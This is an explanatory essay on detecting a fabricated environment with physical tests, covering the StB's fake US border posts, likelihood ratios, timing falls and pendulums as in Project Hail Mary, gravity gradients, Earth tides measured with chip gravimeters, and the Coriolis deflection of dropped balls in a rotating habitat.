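# How to tell a fabricated environment from a real one with physical tests

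## What a fabricated environment is and why physics can expose it

A fabricated environment is one that someone has arranged to give the people inside a false belief about where they are or what is around them. A film set does not count, because the actors know it is a set. A flight simulator counts only if someone puts in a passenger who thinks the aircraft is real. The designer is whoever builds and runs the environment. The subject is the person inside who is trying to find out whether it is genuine. The claimed environment is where the people inside believe they are, either because someone told them or because they never thought to ask.

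Governments have built fabricated environments to deceive people. From 1948 the StB, the Czechoslovak secret police, ran fake US Army posts inside Czechoslovakia, as the historian Igor Lukes recounts in *KAMEN* (2011). An agent posing as an American courier would warn someone that they were about to be arrested and offer an escape to Germany. Other agents then led the group through the woods at night to a lit building that was still in Czechoslovakia. Its office had a large US flag, portraits of Roosevelt and Truman, and a man in American uniform who handed out Lucky Strikes and asked who else wanted to leave.

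Oldrich Malac, a former Interior Ministry official who had spent part of the war in the United States, saw through it. The "German" guards spoke German like foreigners, the officer had picked up his English from sailors, and the typewriter was a Czechoslovak model with a keyboard that would have confused an English speaker. Marie Sterbova, who came through two years later, did not see through it. She filled in a form headed "Guestionaire" and named a soldier who hoped to escape. Even after her arrest, she believed that border guards had kidnapped her from Germany. Although Malac had recognised the deception, he did not escape and got fifteen years of hard labour.

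Malac had to know about accents and keyboards to spot the fake. More people can use tests of gravity, rotation, magnetism and light, because anyone with the formulas can calculate the expected values for a given place, and a designer cannot coach these quantities like actors. Such tests would have helped little at the StB's post, though, because it was within a night's walk of the real border, and a compass or a falling stone behaves much the same on both sides.

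### A room without windows

A voice on an intercom tells a person locked in a windowless room that the room is a basement in London, but it could be something else.

A fabricated environment could be a basement elsewhere on Earth, which is by far the cheapest option. One in Singapore would even have the right wall sockets. It could be a cabin in a rocket whose engine accelerates the floor upward at 9.8 metres per second squared, giving everything in the room its usual weight. No existing engine can sustain that for an hour, but the rocket is still a possibility to consider. The environment could also be on the inner rim of a spinning habitat, a large wheel in space, where the floor keeps pushing the occupant toward the hub and the push feels like weight.

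The occupant of a fabricated environment may be wearing a headset or sitting on a motion platform, a machine that tilts and jolts a seat in time with pictures. In either case, the occupant is in a real room but sees a different one. It is also possible that there is no room at all and a program computes everything the occupant experiences, including their body.

These alternatives to the London claim differ in how much of the scene is false. In the other basement, the rocket or the wheel, everything within reach is ordinary matter and only the claimed location is false. With a headset, the scenery is also false, but the subject's body, including the inner ear, is still real. In a fully computed world, the designer also chooses the laws of nature, which makes the fabrication much harder to expose.

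### When a reading counts as evidence

A check is a measurement whose expected result differs between the claimed environment and some rival to it. If the two results would be the same, measuring more carefully won't help. *What is Evidence?* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, gives the example of a machine that beeps at both winning and losing lottery numbers. The flag in the StB's office was just as useless as a check, because a genuine American post and any competent fake would both have had one.

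The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is how many times more probable a reading is on one hypothesis than on another:

likelihood ratio = P(reading, if hypothesis A is true) ÷ P(reading, if hypothesis B is true)

Malac's typewriter can serve as an example, with invented figures. If one fake post in two had a Czechoslovak machine, because the StB furnished its posts from local stock, and one genuine post in a hundred had one for some odd reason, the ratio would be 0.5 ÷ 0.01, or 50, in favour of a fake. For the flag the ratio is about 1, so the flag is no evidence either way.

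The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains that the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, not on their absolute size. A reading can be very improbable on every hypothesis and still favour whichever one makes it least improbable. A ratio of 50 does not mean the odds are 50 to 1 that the post is fake, because those odds also depend on how plausible a fake was beforehand.

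### The procedure

In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt argued that some sciences advance faster than others because their practitioners routinely devise several hypotheses, design an experiment that will exclude some of them, get a clean result, and start again with the hypotheses that remain. The same routine can be used to test whether a room is fabricated.

1. List the rivals to the claimed environment.
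2. Calculate what each of them predicts, in numbers, before touching an instrument.
3. Choose the check on which the predictions differ most, compared with the error of the instrument.
4. Measure.
5. Repeat with another instrument, preferably one that works on a different principle and that the designer did not supply.

The list comes first because people with a single explanation grow fond of it and start fitting the facts to it, a point Platt takes from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin. A subject who has thought only of the rocket is likely to mistake the sound of water pipes for an engine.

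A simple version of the routine uses an electronic kitchen scale adjusted in London and a bottle with a mass of exactly one kilogram. The subject weighs the bottle on the floor and then on a shelf two metres up.

| Where the subject is | Reading on the floor | Reading on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Basement in London (the claim) | 1000 g | 1000 g |
| Basement in Singapore | 997 g | 997 g |
| Rocket with thrust matched to London's gravity | 1000 g | 1000 g |
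| Wheel of 100 m radius, matched at the floor | 1000 g | 980 g |
| Headset or still motion platform in London, real scale and bottle | 1000 g | 1000 g |
| Fully computed world | whatever the program returns | whatever the program returns |

Gravity at sea level is about 9.812 metres per second squared in London and 9.780 in Singapore, so a spring scale calibrated in London reads about three grams low when it weighs a kilogram in Singapore. In a rotating wheel with a radius of 100 metres, apparent weight is proportional to distance from the hub, so climbing two metres from the rim reduces it by two percent. On Earth, the same climb makes a kilogram appear lighter by less than a milligram.

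The shelf reading can distinguish the wheel from London even with a kitchen scale, but the floor reading cannot, however good the scale. Singapore is a marginal case because the three-gram difference from London may well be within a cheap scale's error. The rocket differs from London by only a fraction of a milligram, which takes a far better instrument to detect.

Platt's essay also has a cautionary example, though he does not offer it as one. In the early seventeenth century, Francis Bacon proposed a test of whether the Earth's attraction causes weight. He would carry two clocks up a tall steeple, one that depended on gravity and one driven by a spring, and see whether the gravity clock slowed down. The logic is excellent, but Step 2 would have shown him that the clocks of his time could not detect the effect. A pendulum clock at the top of a 100-metre steeple loses only about 1.4 seconds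 a day, and those clocks drifted by minutes.

Suppose the scale on the shelf shows 980 grams. That is an anomaly, a reading that differs from what the claimed environment predicts by more than the instrument's error. It is strong evidence against London and for the wheel. A weak battery or tampering by the designer could also explain it, which is why step 5 is there. *Crucial Experiments* (2026) argues that an experiment is crucial if it confirms one of the hypotheses under test and refutes the others, even if it is not decisive, and that standard is enough for the subject with the bottle. Philosophers have often held that crucial experiments are impossible because no experiment can refute every possible rival, but the paper replies that this asks too much.

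### Why one false fact clashes with others

The argument so far depends on the rivals differing somewhere, but a designer who can match the weight on the floor might match everything else as well.

Yudkowsky's *Universal Fire* (2007) starts from a fantasy novel in which the hero travels to the world of Norse myth and finds that his match from home will not strike, though he remains in good health. Yudkowsky objects that this is impossible because "you can't change just one thing." Matches light because phosphorus is highly reactive, and the body stores its energy in a phosphorus compound, adenosine triphosphate (ATP), which almost every metabolic reaction depends on. In the eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier found a broader connection by measuring the heat that animals gave off and the air they used. Breathing, like burning, consumes oxygen and produces heat and carbon dioxide. "Matches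 catch fire when struck" and "humans need air" look like two separate rules, and it took centuries to discover that they are not.

The chemical link is looser than the slogan suggests. Phosphorus in a match burns by combining with oxygen, whereas ATP releases energy without burning, when water splits off a phosphate group. A match can also fail while the person holding it is fine. Some archives and data centres keep the oxygen in their air near 15 percent, rather than the usual 21, to prevent fires. Staff can still walk in, but a match there flares and goes out. The slogan still holds as a claim about physical laws, because nobody can alter how the electrons in phosphorus behave without changing the rest of chemistry. A match that fails to burn in the windowless room is therefore evidence about the air or the match.

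In a physical fabrication the principle works in the subject's favour, because the designer has to use real matter and can't choose which of its behaviours to keep. The builder of the wheel wanted only normal weight at the floor, and spinning the wheel produces it. The same spin unavoidably makes the bottle lighter on the shelf, bends the path of a thrown ball and shows up on a gyroscope.

The companion essay, *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), takes the liar's point of view. Yudkowsky imagines handing a geologist a pebble and saying that it came from the beach at Half Moon Bay, in California. The geologist immediately calls him a liar, perhaps because it is the wrong kind of rock or too rough to have spent years in the surf. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know which sign would give him away. He uses the example to argue that a liar has to falsify every fact connected to the lie,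 including facts that he doesn't know but others do.

Even careful staff miss items on that list. Amnesty International's *Where are the secret prisons?* includes accounts from three Yemeni men whom the United States held in a secret prison in 2004 and 2005. They said the guards usually removed the labels from clothes and water bottles and took the wrappers off the chocolate. But the name Kit Kat was moulded into the bar, and the drinking cups had an American company's name and telephone number embossed on the bottom. The prison was hiding its location rather than faking another one, and these marks revealed more about who ran it than where it was. Still, they were missed even though someone had searched the prisoners' belongings for such clues.

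### Two objections

Yudkowsky used the pebble again in a later essay, in which someone lies that a driveway pebble came from a beach. A geologist replied that most driveway pebbles do come from rivers and beaches, and that most geologists could not tell the difference. A pebble from a mountaintop would have been easier to distinguish from a beach pebble.

This makes the principle harder to apply but doesn't refute it. Two facts can be connected without a given lie disturbing the connection, or disturbing it enough to notice. *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* concedes that the effect can be too small to notice. A penny on Earth pulls on the Moon with an acceleration of the order of 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared, but no astronomer will ever learn from the Moon whether the penny landed heads. One reader doubted even that a pebble reveals the law of gravity, since electrical forces hold it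 together and swamp its own gravity, and added, "It's easy to overestimate how entangled the tangled web is, too."

So the subject has to know that a clash should exist, and how large it should be, before drawing a conclusion from whether it appears. The Earth's rotation acts in opposite directions in London and Sydney, but its effect in a bathroom sink is so weak that the shape of the basin and the leftover motion of the water determine which way the water drains. A subject who relies on the common belief that sinks drain in opposite directions in the two cities has assumed a clash that a short calculation would have ruled out.

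The other objection, raised by readers of *Universal Fire*, is that online games are full of fires and humanlike characters, but their code doesn't include metabolism. In such a world, separate rules govern matches and breathing, so a programmer can switch off one and keep the other. Yudkowsky replied that he was writing about the real world. This is a fair defence of the essay, but it doesn't help a subject who may be inside a game.

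A better approach is to test for effects that are not obvious at a glance. Lavoisier weighed everything before and after burning, including the air. When he burnt finely ground antimony under a magnifying glass, the ashes were a tenth heavier than the metal, and the surrounding air had lost the corresponding weight. A game programmer who writes a rule that candles burn gets a flame and perhaps some smoke. The candle will not go out under an upturned jar, and its wax will not turn into a matching weight of gas, unless the programmer also wrote rules for those effects. In the real world they all follow from the chemistry, but a programmer has to add each one separately, and a subject can quickly test for more effects than most programmers will have included.

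Generated video may look only slightly dreamy to a viewer but show physical anomalies when someone counts frames and measures distances. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) examined falling balls in footage that AI models produced from descriptions. In most of the models' videos, objects fell with an acceleration closer to that on the Moon (1.6 metres per second squared) or Mars (3.7) than on Earth (9.81). The videos also broke Galileo's rule that two balls released together fall equal distances in equal times, whatever their starting heights. The ball released from the greater height lagged behind the other.

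The same researchers then repaired the fault by training a small add-on for one of the models on just 100 examples. The add-on placed the higher ball correctly and brought the acceleration closer to the Earth's. The next version of a computed scene will therefore probably pass a dropped-ball test, so it helps to have another test ready, such as covering a lit candle with a jar.

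## Measuring gravity with a dropped object, a pendulum and a gravimeter

The kitchen scale in the windowless room only compares local gravity with gravity in London, where someone adjusted it. A subject with a ruler and a clock can measure gravity without such a reference by timing a falling object or a pendulum.

### Timing a fall

An object that starts from rest and gains speed steadily at g metres per second squared (m/s²) is moving at gt after t seconds. Its average speed over the fall is half of that, so the distance it covers is

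d = ½gt², which gives g = 2d/t²

In the first chapter of Andy Weir's novel *Project Hail Mary* (2021), Ryland Grace wakes in a round, windowless room with no memory of who he is. Things seem to fall too fast, so he tests gravity by timing a fall. He measures 91 centimetres from the floor to a lab table, then pushes a plastic test tube off the edge as he starts a stopwatch. His first two timings are 0.37 and 0.33 seconds, and the average of twenty is 0.348.

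g = 2 × 0.91 ÷ 0.348² = 15.0 m/s²

The arithmetic is right. On Earth, the same fall would take 0.431 seconds. Grace makes a small mistake by measuring to the underside of the table, when the tube falls from the top. If the tabletop is three centimetres thick, the calculated gravity becomes 15.5 m/s².

Because the time is squared, a percentage error in it doubles in the result. Grace's first two drops, taken singly, would give 13.3 and 16.7 m/s². If his timings scatter by about 0.05 seconds, the result from a single drop is uncertain by 29 percent. Averaging twenty drops divides that uncertainty by the square root of twenty, reducing it to about 1 m/s². His result differs from normal gravity by five times that amount.

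The Science Of's *The First Science Experiment in Project Hail Mary*, by a physics teacher, puts human reaction time at 0.2 to 0.25 seconds and praises Grace for repeating the drop. Repetition reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a delay that is the same every time. If Grace waits to hear the tube land, he stops the watch late and calculates a value for gravity that is too low, so this delay can't explain a high reading. To get 0.348 seconds from a fall on Earth, he would have to press the button 0.083 seconds too early on average. Someone who anticipates the landing might manage that, so his result is strong but not conclusive.

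Dropping the object from two heights removes a constant delay, because the delay cancels when one time is subtracted from the other:

g = 2(√d₂ − √d₁)² ÷ (t₂ − t₁)²

*An Acoustic Demonstration of Galileo's Law of Falling Bodies* (2011) used the same idea. The experimenters timed falls from the sounds of release and landing, and subtracted a constant delay to fit the times from several heights. Their timing was good to within 4.3 milliseconds, or 1.4 percent of the fall time from half a metre, which gives an error of about 3 percent in g. A subject with any sound recorder can repeat the experiment.

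A longer fall also helps, as Kalimullah, Garg and Arun point out in *Motion of a falling object*, but quadrupling the height only doubles the time. Another option is to pool many people's timings, which got one class within 1 percent of g, according to *Investigating Systematic Uncertainty and Experimental Design with Projectile Launchers* (Orzel, Reich and Marr, 2011).

Even with a precise timer, the measured value of gravity can depend on how the data are analyzed. *Efficient Sound Card Based Experimention At Different Levels Of Natural Science Education* (2011) describes a stopwatch built from light sensors and a computer's sound card. It timed five drops of an iron ball, and the results agreed to within 0.24 milliseconds. But when the experimenters dropped a striped strip past a sensor, a curve fitted to its positions gave 9.9 m/s², while a line fitted to its estimated speeds gave 11.1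 m/s². A subject who used only the speeds might have wrongly concluded that they were not on Earth.

### Counting swings

A pendulum spreads one timing error over hundreds of repeats. When the bob of a pendulum of length L is a small distance x to one side, the string leans by an angle of about x/L, and gravity pulls the bob back toward the middle with an acceleration of gx/L. Whenever the pull grows in proportion to the distance like this, every swing takes the same time. If the acceleration is ω² times the distance, that time is 2π/ω. Here ω² is g/L, so the period, T, of one full swing there and back is

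T = 2π√(L/g), which gives g = 4π²L/T²

Grace ties a tape measure to some nylon thread, hangs it from a hatch and counts 346 full swings in ten minutes. The period is 600 ÷ 346, or 1.734 seconds. If he stops the watch 0.2 seconds early or late, the period is off by one part in 3,000. The same mistake in timing a single fall would put the measured time off by 57 percent.

The count doesn't confirm his 15 m/s², however, because Weir gives the length of the thread only as "a few feet". A pendulum 1.14 metres long would make 346 swings in ten minutes at 15 m/s², but so would one of 75 centimetres in normal gravity. To calculate g, a subject has to measure the pendulum's length from the pivot to the centre of the bob, and an error of a millimetre in a metre changes the result by 0.1 percent. Grace can skip this because he only wants to compare gravity on two floors, and he uses the same thread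 on both.

A pendulum's period increases slightly with the width of its swing, although Weir also has Grace say that it stays the same. A pendulum that swings 20 degrees to each side takes about 0.8 percent longer per swing than one that barely moves, so Grace would count two or three fewer swings out of 346 if the swing stayed that wide. The bob should start from the same small angle each time.

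*The path and the multi-teaching issues in the coupled pendulum and mass-spring* (2009) describes a physics course in which students, too, choose the pendulum after comparing it with free fall, because it is easier and more precise. They measure the total time for five swings fifty times, then do the same for ten swings.

Both methods need an accurate ruler and clock. A questioner on Physics Stack Exchange asks what Grace could have learned without a calibrated stopwatch. Grace could have learned little about absolute values. Both formulas divide a length by the square of a time, so an error in the ruler or the watch changes both results by the same factor. A stopwatch that ran 24 percent fast would turn 15 m/s² into a normal-looking 9.8 in both experiments, and their agreement wouldn't reveal the error. The subject can check the ruler against their own height and, very roughly, the watch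 against their pulse. Comparing gravity on two floors is safer because the watch then only has to run at a steady rate.

### How large a wheel could hide from the pendulum

Grace suspects a centrifuge, so he takes the pendulum down a ladder and repeats the count 4.5 metres lower. He gets 346 again.

Since apparent gravity in a wheel is proportional to the distance from the hub, and the number of swings in a fixed time goes up with the square root of gravity, moving a height h further from the hub of a wheel of radius R raises a count of N by about Nh/2R. If the change was less than one whole swing, then

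R > Nh/2 = 346 × 4.5 ÷ 2 ≈ 780 metres

If Grace could have noticed half a swing, the minimum is 1,560 metres. Weir's figure for a centrifuge in space, 1,280 metres, is between this and the one-swing minimum. The 4.5-metre figure is a little doubtful because it requires the floor to be a metre thick. Grace measures just over 2.5 metres from the hatch handle to the floor and guesses another metre from the ceiling below to the pendulum. With 3.5 metres, the one-swing minimum falls to about 600 metres.

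Grace also considers a centrifuge on Earth, and two versions of the text are in circulation. One gives a radius of 446 metres and a speed of 48 metres per second. The other, which trangnkp quotes in *Project Hail Mary*, a reader's notes on the book's formulas, gives 700 metres and 88 metres per second. The first pair produces 5.2 m/s² of centrifugal acceleration, which is the half g that Grace seems to be missing. But the Earth pulls downward and the spin pushes sideways, so the two combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. Reaching a total of 15 m/s² therefore takes about 11 m/s² from the spin, and the second pair produces 11.1 m/s².

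Grace could have got a much more precise result with the same equipment by timing 346 swings instead of counting swings for ten minutes. A count is accurate only to about one swing, or 1.7 seconds, while a stopwatch is accurate to about 0.2 seconds. If the times had been equal to that accuracy, they would have ruled out any wheel in space with a radius of less than about 7 kilometres.

### Telling places on Earth apart

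At sea level, g ranges from about 9.780 m/s² at the equator to 9.832 m/s² at the poles. It is lower at the equator because the Earth's spin reduces it and the equatorial bulge puts the ground further from the Earth's centre. Grace's figure of 15 m/s² is so far outside this range that even a crude drop test can rule out the Earth's surface. Using g to tell one city from another is much harder.

| Comparison | Difference in g (m/s²) | Effect on ten minutes of pendulum swings | Error in a one-metre string that would hide it |
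|---|---|---|---|
| Equator and pole | 0.052 | 1.6 s | 5 mm |
| London and Singapore | 0.032 | 1.0 s | 3 mm |
| One kilometre of altitude | 0.0031 | 0.09 s | 0.3 mm |
| One degree of latitude, near 45° | 0.0009 | 0.03 s | 0.1 mm |
| One storey of a building (3 m) | 0.000009 | 0.0003 s | 0.001 mm |

A careful subject could tell London from Singapore by measuring gravity with a pendulum. To tell London from Paris, which are less than three degrees apart in latitude, the subject would need a stiff rod instead of a thread, an accurate ruler and hours of timed swings.

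A measured value of g can contradict a claimed location, but even a perfect measurement cannot identify a place, because many places have the same g. Rising a kilometre in a balloon reduces g as much as travelling 3.4 degrees toward the equator, and dense or light rock nearby can shift it by several ten-thousandths of a metre per second squared.

### A planet or a rocket

A pendulum in London should give a reading of 9.812 m/s², but so would one in a rocket accelerating at that rate in deep space.

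A ball released on Earth accelerates toward the floor, while in an accelerating rocket the ball coasts and the floor accelerates toward it. A heavy ball and a light one land together in the rocket because the same floor comes up to meet both. They also land together on Earth, leaving aside air resistance, because gravity accelerates all masses equally. Einstein took this match to be exact and built his theory of gravity on it. This equivalence principle means that no measurement at a single point can distinguish gravity from steady acceleration. A gravimeter, which measures g, therefore can't tell them apart either.

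Grace is in such a rocket. The Daily Nexus's *On the scientific accuracy of the book "Project Hail Mary"* (2026) explains that its engines accelerate it at one and a half times Earth's gravity throughout his experiments. His equal counts were good evidence against a small centrifuge, but either thrust or a heavy planet could have produced them. He rules out a planet by remembering that no solid body in the solar system has gravity that strong.

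### How gravity changes with height

The principle holds only in a region small enough for gravity to be the same throughout. A planet's gravity weakens with height, at a rate called the gravity gradient. The gradient's unit is metres per second squared per metre, which simplifies to "per second squared".

Gravity outside the Earth falls off with the square of the distance r from its centre, so climbing a small height reduces it by twice that height divided by r:

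Earth: 2g/r = 2 × 9.81 ÷ 6,371,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ per second squared

At the rim of a wheel, apparent gravity is ω²R, where ω is now the rate of rotation. Dividing that by the radius gives the gradient:

Wheel: g/R = 9.81 ÷ 100 ≈ 0.098 per second squared, for a radius of 100 metres

In a rigid rocket accelerating at g, the nose and tail have almost the same acceleration. Relativity requires the nose to accelerate very slightly less, with a gradient of g²/c², where c is the speed of light. That is about 10⁻¹⁵ per second squared, three billion times smaller than the gradient in the Earth's gravity.

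| Environment, with 9.81 m/s² at the floor | Gradient (per second squared) | Loss of g two metres up (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.000006 |
| Rocket | 10⁻¹⁵ | practically none |
| Wheel, 100 m radius | 0.098 | 0.196 |
| Wheel, 1 km radius | 0.0098 | 0.0196 |

The gravity gradient in the 100-metre wheel is about 32,000 times the Earth's, which is why the bottle weighed 20 grams less on the shelf. A one-metre pendulum raised by two metres in the wheel would make three fewer swings in ten minutes. To match the Earth's gradient, the wheel would need a radius of about 3,200 kilometres, half that of the Earth.

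Two plumb lines can distinguish the wheel from Earth without a clock. In the wheel, they point away from the hub, so they spread apart toward the floor. If the room is four metres wide in the direction of spin, two-metre lines hung at opposite walls will be eight centimetres closer at the top than at the bottom. On Earth, the same lines would be about a thousandth of a millimetre closer at the bottom. A dropped object will also land to one side in the wheel, which is a separate check for rotation.

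Telling the Earth from a rocket requires detecting a change of one part in a million between one storey and the next, which a phone can't do. *Field Tests of a Portable MEMS Gravimeter* (Middlemiss, Bramsiepe and colleagues, 2017) reports that phone accelerometers cannot resolve changes below about 0.0006 m/s² in a second of measurement. (An earlier paper from the same group gives a figure some 260 times smaller for an iPhone, probably because someone wrote milligals instead of thousandths of g.) A resolution of 0.0006 m/s² is ample for the 100-metre wheel, where lifting the phone two metres changes the reading by more than 300 times that amount. The difference in g between London and Singapore is also well above 0.0006 m/s², but a phone's zero point is often wrong by more than that difference, so the phone is useful for comparing two heights but poor at measuring g itself. The subject should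 keep the phone in the same orientation and take a third reading back at the floor, in case the sensor has warmed up and drifted.

Averaging reduces random noise, but slowly. Detecting the change in gravity over one storey on Earth would take more than an hour of phone readings on each floor, and the phone's zero point would have to drift by less than a millionth of g throughout. Phones are far less stable than that.

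Middlemiss and colleagues measured how the Earth's gravity changes with height in a lift, using a silicon chip made by the same methods as a phone's accelerometer. With its vacuum chamber and electronics, the device weighed about 10 kilograms. They levelled it on the lift floor, let it settle and took readings for five minutes. They then rode 20.7 metres to the other end of the shaft and repeated the process, collecting four sets of readings in all. Going back and forth let them separate a real difference in gravity, which reverses with each trip, from instrument drift, which continues in one direction. Gravity was 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ m/s² weaker at the top, a difference about 14 times the scatter in the readings.

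This result would let a subject rule out a rocket, where there would be no difference, and a wheel of any plausible size, where the difference would be far larger. But the result was also 30 percent lower than the 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ given by the formula for the Earth. The researchers attribute this to the soil and rock around the bottom nine metres of the shaft, which pull upward on an instrument in the basement and downward on one at the top. They roughly estimate that this effect accounts for most of the discrepancy. A subject who treated every departure from 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ as proof of fabrication would have wrongly concluded that this real building in Glasgow was fabricated.

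A designer could try to give a rocket an Earthlike gravity gradient by hiding a heavy ball under the floor. The gradient at the surface of a uniform sphere depends only on its density, so a ball of any size would produce the right gradient at its surface if its density matched the Earth's average, 5.5 times that of water. But a ball 10 metres in radius would weigh 23,000 tonnes, and two metres above it the gradient would have fallen to 58 percent of its surface value. On Earth, the gradient is practically the same on every floor of a building, apart from the effects of nearby ground and walls.

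### The daily tide in gravity

Gravity in a real basement also changes during the day. The Moon pulls harder on the side of the Earth that faces it than on the Earth's centre, and harder on the centre than on the far side. A person with the Moon overhead or directly underfoot is therefore slightly lighter, and a person with the Moon on the horizon slightly heavier. The largest reduction is

2GMr/d³

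where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Moon's mass, d is its distance and r is the Earth's radius. This comes to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ m/s² for the Moon and about half as much for the Sun, which is far heavier but also far more distant. Gravimeter makers use the microgal (µGal), which is 10⁻⁸ m/s² or roughly a billionth of g, so the figures are about 110 and 50 µGal. With the Earth's own flexing included, g can vary by nearly 300 µGal between high and low. A 70-kilogram person gains and loses about 20 milligrams.

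The tidal variation in gravity is useful to a subject because anyone can calculate it for a given place and date. The Moon's main tide repeats every 12 hours and 25 minutes, and the combined tide is larger around new and full Moon, when the Sun and Moon line up. The twice-daily part is about two and a half times larger in Singapore than in London and peaks at different hours. A rocket far from Earth would have no such tide.

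A phone can't detect the tide either, because it would have to average its readings for about 11 hours to resolve a change that small, and by then the tide would have reversed. Conventional gravimeters record the tide easily, but a captive is unlikely to have one. *Measurement of the Earth tides with a MEMS gravimeter* (Middlemiss, Samarelli and colleagues, *Nature*, 2016) describes two. The FG5 times a falling mass, as Grace did, but weighs 150 kilograms. The CG5 uses a mass on a spring and weighs 8 kilograms. Each costs over $100,000.

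One gravimeter's sensor was a silicon chip the size of a postage stamp. A small mass hung inside it from silicon strips five thousandths of a millimetre wide, soft enough that the mass bobbed only 2.3 times a second. A softer support lets the mass move further for a given change in gravity, but the full tide still shifted it by only about 14 millionths of a millimetre. A lamp cast the mass's shadow on a light detector, which measured the movement. The temperature had to hold steady to a thousandth of a degree, because a change of that size altered the reading as much as a 25 µGal change in gravity. Over five days in Glasgow in March 2015, the readings followed the calculated tide with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match.

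The researchers in Glasgow used the known tide to set the instrument's scale, which was reasonable because they already knew they were on Earth. A subject who did the same could use only the tide's shape and timing as evidence, not its size.

Chip gravimeters have become far less noisy since 2016, but their drift has hardly improved. The 2016 chip had noise of 40 µGal in one second of measurement. *A high-sensitivity MEMS gravimeter with a large dynamic range* reported 8 µGal in 2019, *A μGal MOEMS gravimeter designed with free-form anti-springs* reported 1.1 µGal in 2025, and a force-balanced chip reached 0.1 µGal in 2026. Drift, the slow change in the reading when gravity is constant, was under 150 µGal a day in the 2016 chip and 153 µGal a day in the 2025 device. *Ultralow loss torsion micropendula for chipscale gravimetry* (2024) describes a very low-noise pendulum on a chip that is steady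 only to about 500 µGal, more than the whole tidal change in gravity.

Steady drift in a gravimeter is tolerable because it adds a sloping line to the readings, which can be separated from the tide's waves. Prasad, Middlemiss and colleagues (2021) report in *A Nineteen Day Earth Tide Measurement with a MEMS Gravimeter* that their instrument drifted by 268 µGal a day. After they removed the drift, its readings had a correlation of 0.979 with the calculated tide.

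A daily cycle in the room's temperature is a bigger problem, because it can look like a tide. The Moon's tide arrives about 50 minutes later each day and a heating timer's cycle does not, but separating a 12-hour rhythm from one of 12 hours and 25 minutes takes about 15 days of readings. Five days is too short, but the nineteen-day record is long enough, as is the month-long record in *Detection of the Earth Tides by Diamagnetic Levitation* (Fuchs, Simcox and colleagues, 2026).

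Fuchs and colleagues' sensor, in Southampton, is a sheet of graphite that floats above an array of magnets while a laser tracks its height. It drifts by less than 100 µGal a day. The record agrees well with the calculated tide when the Sun and Moon are roughly in line and less well when they are not, and some peaks have an extra shoulder. They attribute the shoulder to sideways motion of the graphite, but have yet to model it in three dimensions. A specialist's record of a genuine tide can therefore include a feature that nobody predicted.

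A designer with a rocket could also fake a tide by varying the thrust along the calculated curve. By the equivalence principle, a gravimeter at one point would then give the same readings as it would in a real tide. The engine would have to keep its thrust on that curve to much better than three parts in ten million for days. Even then, the acceleration would change by the same amount on every floor, so the gravity gradient would still be missing.

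## Testing for rotation with a falling ball, a long pendulum and a gyroscope

Under the equivalence principle, steady thrust can pass for gravity, but rotation can still be detected. Moving objects veer in a turning room, and a gyroscope can measure how fast the room turns without a view outside. The basement in London turns once a day with the Earth, a wheel with a radius of 100 metres turns three times a minute, and a rocket flying straight doesn't turn.

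### A ball dropped in a spinning wheel

Seen from outside the wheel, a dropped ball travels in a straight line. The hand carries the ball in a circle until the release. After that, ignoring air resistance, nothing pushes the ball, so it keeps its speed and direction until it hits the floor. The hand travels the same distance in that time, but the ball is moving away from the hub, so it covers a smaller angle and lands behind the person who dropped it.

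To that person, the ball seems to drift against the spin as it falls. *Ringworld*, Larry Niven's novel of 1970, calls this direction antispinward and the opposite one spinward, according to *Coriolis Effect In A Rotating Space Habitat*. Since nothing inside the wheel pushes the ball sideways, a calculation made there has to add an extra term, the Coriolis acceleration. This is the sideways acceleration that a moving object appears to have when watched from a rotating place:

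Coriolis acceleration = 2Ωv

Here Ω is the rate of rotation in radians per second (a full turn is 2π radians), and v is the object's speed at right angles to the axis of rotation. A ball that has fallen for t seconds is moving at gt, so its sideways acceleration is 2Ωgt. Adding that up over the fall gives a sideways speed of Ωgt² and a sideways distance of

d = Ωgt³/3

A fall from height h lasts √(2h/g) seconds, and apparent gravity at the floor of a wheel of radius R is Ω²R. Substituting both gives

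d = (2√2/3) × h√(h/R) ≈ 0.94 h√(h/R)

The rate of rotation cancels out because a slower wheel has both a weaker Coriolis acceleration and weaker gravity, so the ball falls for longer and lands in the same place. A designer can reduce the deflection only by building a bigger wheel. Hall (1993), in *The Architecture of Artificial Gravity*, likewise found that only a very large radius makes motion look normal. The subject can also rearrange the formula to find the radius, which is about 0.89h³/d². If a ball falls two metres and lands 27 centimetres to one side, the radius is about 98 metres.

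The National Space Society's *Dropping the Ball in a Rotating Space Settlement* describes a simulated six-metre drop in a habitat with a radius of 224 metres that turns twice a minute. The ball lands "about a meter or so" to one side, and the formula gives 0.93 metres.

It is slightly low because it treats gravity as constant during the fall. Hall (1999), in *Inhabiting Artificial Gravity*, derives the exact result from the view outside. If the ball starts at radius r and travels a straight distance S = √(R² − r²) to the floor, then

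d = R × [S/r − arctan(S/r)]

with the angle in radians. That gives 0.95 metres for the simulated drop. The short formula falls short by roughly the fraction h/R, so it is good to 2 percent for a two-metre drop in a 100-metre wheel but poor in a small centrifuge.

| Wheel radius, with normal gravity at the floor | Time for one turn | Deflection in a 2 m drop, short formula | Exact deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
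| 12.5 m | 7 s | 75 cm | 91 cm |
| 100 m | 20 s | 27 cm | 27 cm |
| 900 m | 1 minute | 8.9 cm | 8.9 cm |
| 4 km | 2 minutes | 4.2 cm | 4.2 cm |
| 3,200 km | 1 hour | 1.5 mm | 1.5 mm |

People in the smallest of these wheels would probably feel ill before they dropped a ball. Hall cites experiments in which even highly susceptible people had few or no symptoms at one turn a minute, but pilots had still not fully adapted to ten turns a minute after twelve days. The 900-metre wheel is therefore about the smallest that could provide normal gravity without making anyone sick, and a ball dropped there would still land nearly nine centimetres off.

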